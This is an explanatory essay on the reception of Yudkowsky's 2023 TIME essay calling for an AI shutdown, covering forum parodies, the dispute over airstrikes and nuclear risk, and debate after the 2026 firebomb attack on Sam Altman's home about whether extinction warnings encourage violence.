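Portia, a commenter who thought the joke had a point, complained that people who worry about the far future always give a horrifying but improbable scenario more weight than certain harm. Portia compared this to "shooting your own child lest it grow up to kill you one day". Portia still wanted people to take the risk from AI very seriously, but preferred measures that would do good even if the danger turned out not to be real, such as more funding for safety research. This is a reasonable policy for someone unsure of the risk, but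 Portia's criticism doesn't apply to Yudkowsky, because he thought extinction was close to certain and was writing about children already alive.

Most of the other commenters tried to outdo Barnett. TurnTrout warned that people could still imagine technology, and that a malign superintelligence might take control of them through their thoughts. TekhneMakre answered in the style of the essay's opening, calling for a worldwide ban on pursuing any goal, with no exception for going out for milk, and for an international alliance to enforce it by teasing. Shmi wanted a lifeless planet, because life might evolve intelligence again, and Celarix proposed destroying the universe.

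Natália joked that Barnett had commissioned the post from GPT-4 and deleted a note that the model had added. Natália also supplied the supposed note, in which GPT-4 pleads with readers not to mistake an imitation of Yudkowsky's style for its own opinion. The joke is not evidence that a model wrote the parody. A few people took the parody seriously, including A_S_Mikael, who objected that humanity should learn to use technology well instead of destroying it.

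### Later quotation and satire

Later uses of the closing lines are hard to find. The clearest is in *Prominent transhumanist on Artificial General Intelligence*, an undated All Israel News report on a panel at the SXSW conference in Texas. Yudkowsky told the audience "We are not ready", the words that begin the closing lines, and said that nobody knows how to design a superintelligent AI that follows human intentions. The reporter, Jacob Leonard Rosenberg, then quoted the ending of the 2023 essay, including the clause about children, but stopped before "Shut it down".

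Rosenberg, an evangelical Christian, welcomed the call for a halt but didn't share the fear behind it, because he believes God won't let the builders of AI overturn divine decrees. He also quoted an interview in which Yudkowsky said he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about each other. Rosenberg concluded that Yudkowsky values human beings less than digital minds. But Yudkowsky had added that the world faces no such choice and that worthy successors wouldn't kill people. Those remarks fit the essay's closing lines better than Rosenberg's reading does.

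Other writers recall a different part of the essay. A profile in DT Next, an Indian newspaper, published around the time of the 2025 book, mentions Yudkowsky's willingness to bomb data centres, which the profile's author says he doesn't share. Protest signs and speeches are harder to trace to the essay, because "Shut it down" is a common chant and accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, could shout "Build it" without having read Yudkowsky. There seems to be no good evidence connecting any particular sign, speech or slogan to the closing lines.

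Since 2025, the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which states the prediction in six words, has given satirists an easier target. In *AI Doomsday Scold Dismayed That People Keep Making Plans*, Eckleburg (2026) congratulates Yudkowsky on a title that removes all ambiguity, then has him despair because a family in Connecticut has booked a cruise for February. "There shouldn't even be a February," says the fictional Yudkowsky. Couples also open college funds for newborns, and homeowners install thirty-year roofs. The joke is that nobody has changed their plans, though in reality some people have, as MIRI's policy on retirement savings shows.

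## The dispute over airstrikes, nuclear war and violence

Most of the measures in the TIME essay are familiar regulations, such as limits on training runs and records of chip sales. Critics mainly attacked Yudkowsky's proposals for dealing with a country that refuses to join the moratorium. If intelligence agencies find that one is building a GPU cluster, he writes, other states should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." In the next paragraph, he asks governments to make preventing extinction by AI "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange" and says allied nuclear states should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

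These demands follow from his prediction that one superhuman AI anywhere would kill everyone, since a moratorium would then protect nobody if a single country ignored it. But the essay describes no steps between finding the cluster and bombing it. Daniel_Eth, who defended the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumed that diplomacy and then economic sanctions would come first, and thought smaller countries might give in. In a later post, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky put diplomacy first and said that TIME had given him only one day to write the essay.

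### Did he want to threaten countries with nuclear attack?

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". His essay makes no such proposal. The airstrike he describes would target a datacenter, and he says the allies should accept a risk of nuclear war, but does not propose that they start one. Vice printed both passages, so readers could check its claim against his words.

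The headline is more accurate than the article's opening. Yudkowsky ranked preventing extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange, so he would presumably choose nuclear war over extinction if those were the only options. He didn't say that any advanced AI would be worse than nuclear war.

Vice's stronger objection was that if the United States or China bombed a datacenter in the other's territory, it would start a war between two nuclear powers. A full nuclear exchange would kill billions of people and starve billions more. Yudkowsky hoped the two countries would be on the same side, and wrote that China would need to see that the US wasn't seeking an advantage. But if China refused to join and built a large cluster, his rule would require the strike Vice described.

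People who thought Yudkowsky favoured nuclear strikes may have got the idea from an earlier podcast. Readers commenting on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* quote him imagining a treaty under which the US and China would both use nuclear weapons to enforce a ban. They also quote his later apology, in which he withdraws the phrasing and the example and explains that he had been picturing a world that had already survived. Vice cited only the essay, which describes no such treaty.

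### The two addenda

In the first addendum to the cross-posted essay, dated 30 March 2023, Yudkowsky argues that every law rests on force. People who defy a law go to jail, and guards may shoot them if they try to escape. He says an effective treaty may likewise require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He thinks writers have a duty to admit this, and resents critics who called his proposal "violence" because he had been frank about what enforcing it could involve.

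Yudkowsky distinguishes lawful force, which states use under law or treaty, from violence by private persons. For example, he opposes local rules that block new housing, which he admits police would ultimately enforce with guns, but he doesn't endorse shooting the city councillor responsible. He acknowledges that the distinction is not a complete guide to right and wrong. Some lawful force is bad, and he thinks one can make a case for John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery.

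In the second addendum, a day later, Yudkowsky denied having suggested nuclear strikes. He said he meant that allies should destroy the datacenter even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate with them. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

Yudkowsky wanted governments to announce all this in advance. Suppose Britain, the US and China are so afraid of large GPU clusters that they would bomb a Russian one whatever Russia threatened. If Russia thinks they are bluffing and builds the cluster, they bomb it, starting a war neither side expected. A clear warning might have stopped Russia from building. As Yudkowsky points out, this reasoning holds even if the three countries are wrong about AI. It is therefore a good argument for stating such a policy plainly once governments have it, but it doesn't show that they should adopt one.

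The second addendum refutes Vice's claim about nuclear threats but deals less well with the essay's harshest wording. Yudkowsky quotes his own sentence about running "some risk" but replaces the first half with an ellipsis, omitting the words that rank preventing extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange. He also never says how much risk he means by "some".

Critics had also pointed out that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them. Yudkowsky agreed, and called an alliance that would strike an outsider "extraordinary". He gave as a precedent Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. JWS, another forum member, cited the same raid and Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria, neither of which led to a full-scale war. Jason, also a member, replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons,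 and that nobody was proposing to bomb Russia.

Jason was right. The Osirak raid shows that a state can destroy a facility abroad without starting a large war when the target country has no nuclear weapons, but Yudkowsky's hardest case is a country that has them. The raid is also an awkward example of lawful force, because the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it as a violation of the UN Charter. A police officer enforcing a national law has authority that an alliance would lack if it bombed a country outside its treaty, unless governments first changed international law.

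In 2026 Yudkowsky took up the problem again, this time imagining that North Korea, with about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds a datacenter that nobody can monitor. The US and China would threaten to destroy the datacenter with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, since it would expect to be worse off afterwards. This reasoning is plausible for a small nuclear power facing two large ones, but Russia has thousands of warheads and would have far more reason to expect the countries threatening it to back down.

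Yudkowsky also complained that opponents had invented a quotation about "bombing datacenters", and he is right that the essay never uses those words. The phrase is less unfair as a loose summary, because an airstrike on a datacenter is a bombing, but it leaves out that states would carry out the strikes, and only to enforce a ban.

### Would the risk of war be worth taking?

Whether anyone should accept such a risk depends heavily on p(doom), as a rough calculation with illustrative figures shows. Suppose a moratorium would halve the chance of extinction for 8 billion people, but add a 10% chance of a war that kills 5 billion. The expected loss from the war is 0.5 billion lives, and the expected gain from the lower extinction risk is 4 billion lives multiplied by p(doom).

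| p(doom), illustrative | Expected lives saved | Expected lives lost in war | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.96 billion | 0.5 billion | +3.46 billion |
| 20% | 0.8 billion | 0.5 billion | +0.3 billion |
| 1% | 0.04 billion | 0.5 billion | −0.46 billion |

The gain equals the loss at a p(doom) of 12.5%. Yudkowsky's estimate of 99% is far above this, and an estimate of 1% is far below it. One forum member who put the risk under 20% thought the plan insane and likely to get everyone killed. With these figures, that verdict would be right if the member's estimate were 10% but wrong if it were 19%.

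The other assumptions matter just as much. If the moratorium removed only a tenth of the danger, p(doom) would have to exceed 62.5% to justify it. If it added a 1% chance of war instead of 10%, a p(doom) above 1.25% would be enough. Nobody can reliably estimate how much danger the moratorium would remove or how likely it would be to cause a war, so two people with the same p(doom) could reasonably disagree about the airstrikes.

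The calculation also counts some people twice, since some of those who die in the war would otherwise have died in the extinction. Correcting for this, and treating the two risks as independent, lowers the break-even only slightly, to about 11.8%. The calculation leaves out larger considerations on both sides. Extinction would prevent all future generations from being born, while a war that left 3 billion people alive might not. But a moratorium would delay whatever cures and wealth AI might bring, and a war could destroy the alliance that enforces it. An unrestricted race to build AI might also lead to war. A count of expected deaths also omits the view, held by many people, that it is worse for a government to start a war than to fail to prevent a disaster of the same size.

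### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In his first addendum, Yudkowsky warned that calling a treaty "violence" might encourage actual terrorism. Three years later, after a firebomb attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, some people argued that warnings about AI like Yudkowsky's had encouraged the attack.

In the federal *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, travelled to San Francisco and threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's property at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026. The device set fire to the top of a driveway gate but injured nobody. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, kerosene and a lighter.

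They also found a three-part document he had apparently written. In the first part, "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that if he was going to urge others to kill, he must "lead by example". He listed names and addresses of AI executives and investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

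In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice announced that it had charged a Texas man with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. The first charge carries five to twenty years in prison. He also faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News. Prosecutors say the intended victims were Altman and a security guard. He could face 19 years to life on the state charges, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home*.

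Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court in May, Rodriguez reported for the Associated Press. His public defender, Diamond Ward, accused prosecutors of turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were trying to identify a young woman who had called Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout.

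At a hearing on 8 July, a judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that Ward said he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment. He had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but the defence wasn't seeking it at that stage. It is unclear whether the August hearing took place.

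His links to organised activism seem to have been slight. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that about two years earlier he had joined the public Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI. PauseAI counted 34 messages from him, none explicitly calling for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Holly Elmore, who runs the separate PauseAI US, said he had never held an official role. Another group, Stop AI, said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting.

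There seems to be no evidence that the accused had read the TIME essay, let alone that its closing lines influenced him. Villalobos mentions neither Yudkowsky nor anything the accused had read. The phrase "impending extinction" shows that he shared the fear in those lines, but many other people have written about extinction, including some in the chat he had joined.

### Does predicting extinction cause violence?

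Altman at first linked the attack to a critical profile of him published shortly before, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home*. Others blamed people who warn of extinction. The Verge quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, who told "doomers" to look at "what they have helped incite" and called the attack the logical outcome of the 2025 book's title. Altman said that much criticism of his industry came from sincere concern about the stakes.

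Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that nobody should be surprised if constant predictions of imminent extinction drive someone to extreme action. In her view, apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers in search of a purpose, even if the speaker never calls for violence. She named Yudkowsky as an example. She also pointed to an earlier warning sign from November 2025, when OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Stop AI says it removed him from the group that year.

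Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who studies anti-technology extremism, warned Goldman against treating all critics of AI alike. He distinguished groups that want to destroy technology by force from those that want regulation or a pause, and thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of the latter. He also feared the effect of ignoring them. The Luddites, English textile workers who opposed the unrestrained introduction of machines, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns.

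Weiss-Blatt's mechanism is plausible, and the accused man's document suggests that fear of extinction was part of his thinking. But a single case can't show how often such warnings lead to violence, and if his lawyer is right about psychosis, it's even harder to tell what part the warnings played. Even if they contributed, it wouldn't follow that people should stop giving them. Someone who honestly expects a disaster has to be able to say so, and a frightened listener's reaction doesn't change how likely extinction is.

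The full essay makes clear that Yudkowsky wanted governments to do the shutting down, but "Shut it down" has no subject, so a reader who sees only the closing lines can't tell who he wanted to act.

### Yudkowsky's answer in 2026

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, written after the attack, Yudkowsky said that Altman should have to fear only predictable enforcement of the law, and no "fire in the night". He argued that people can learn what the law forbids and avoid its penalties, but can't avoid an attacker whose rules they don't know. His proposed ban had also become more specific. Governments would collect the specialised chips in a limited number of datacenters and allow their use only under international supervision.

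Yudkowsky mainly argued that private violence can't stop superhuman AI. A ban has to work everywhere, because an AI built in Iceland could kill people in every other country. If one executive disappeared, the company would appoint another. If one company closed, its rivals would buy its chips. Stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He compared violence to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer, which wouldn't work no matter how desperate the parent was.

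One reader objected that the comparison misses how an attacker might think. Altman, unlike a puppy, has some influence on AI, so the attacker may have hoped to gain time. Yudkowsky's argument allows for a small delay, so he also needs his second claim, that violence makes the public and politicians less sympathetic to a movement. The evidence for this is mixed. Another reader cited a 2021 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments by Orazani and colleagues, in which news of nonviolent protest raised support for a cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while news of violent protest had no clear effect. These experiments measured opinions after people read an article, and an attempted murder could easily do more damage than a violent protest.

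Some readers were uneasy that Yudkowsky had said much more about whether violence works than about whether it is wrong. When people on Twitter asked whether he would approve of terrorism if it could stop AI, he denied having said so and linked to his older essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that people dwell on the practical argument because it is less obvious, and that nearly everyone already agrees such violence is immoral.
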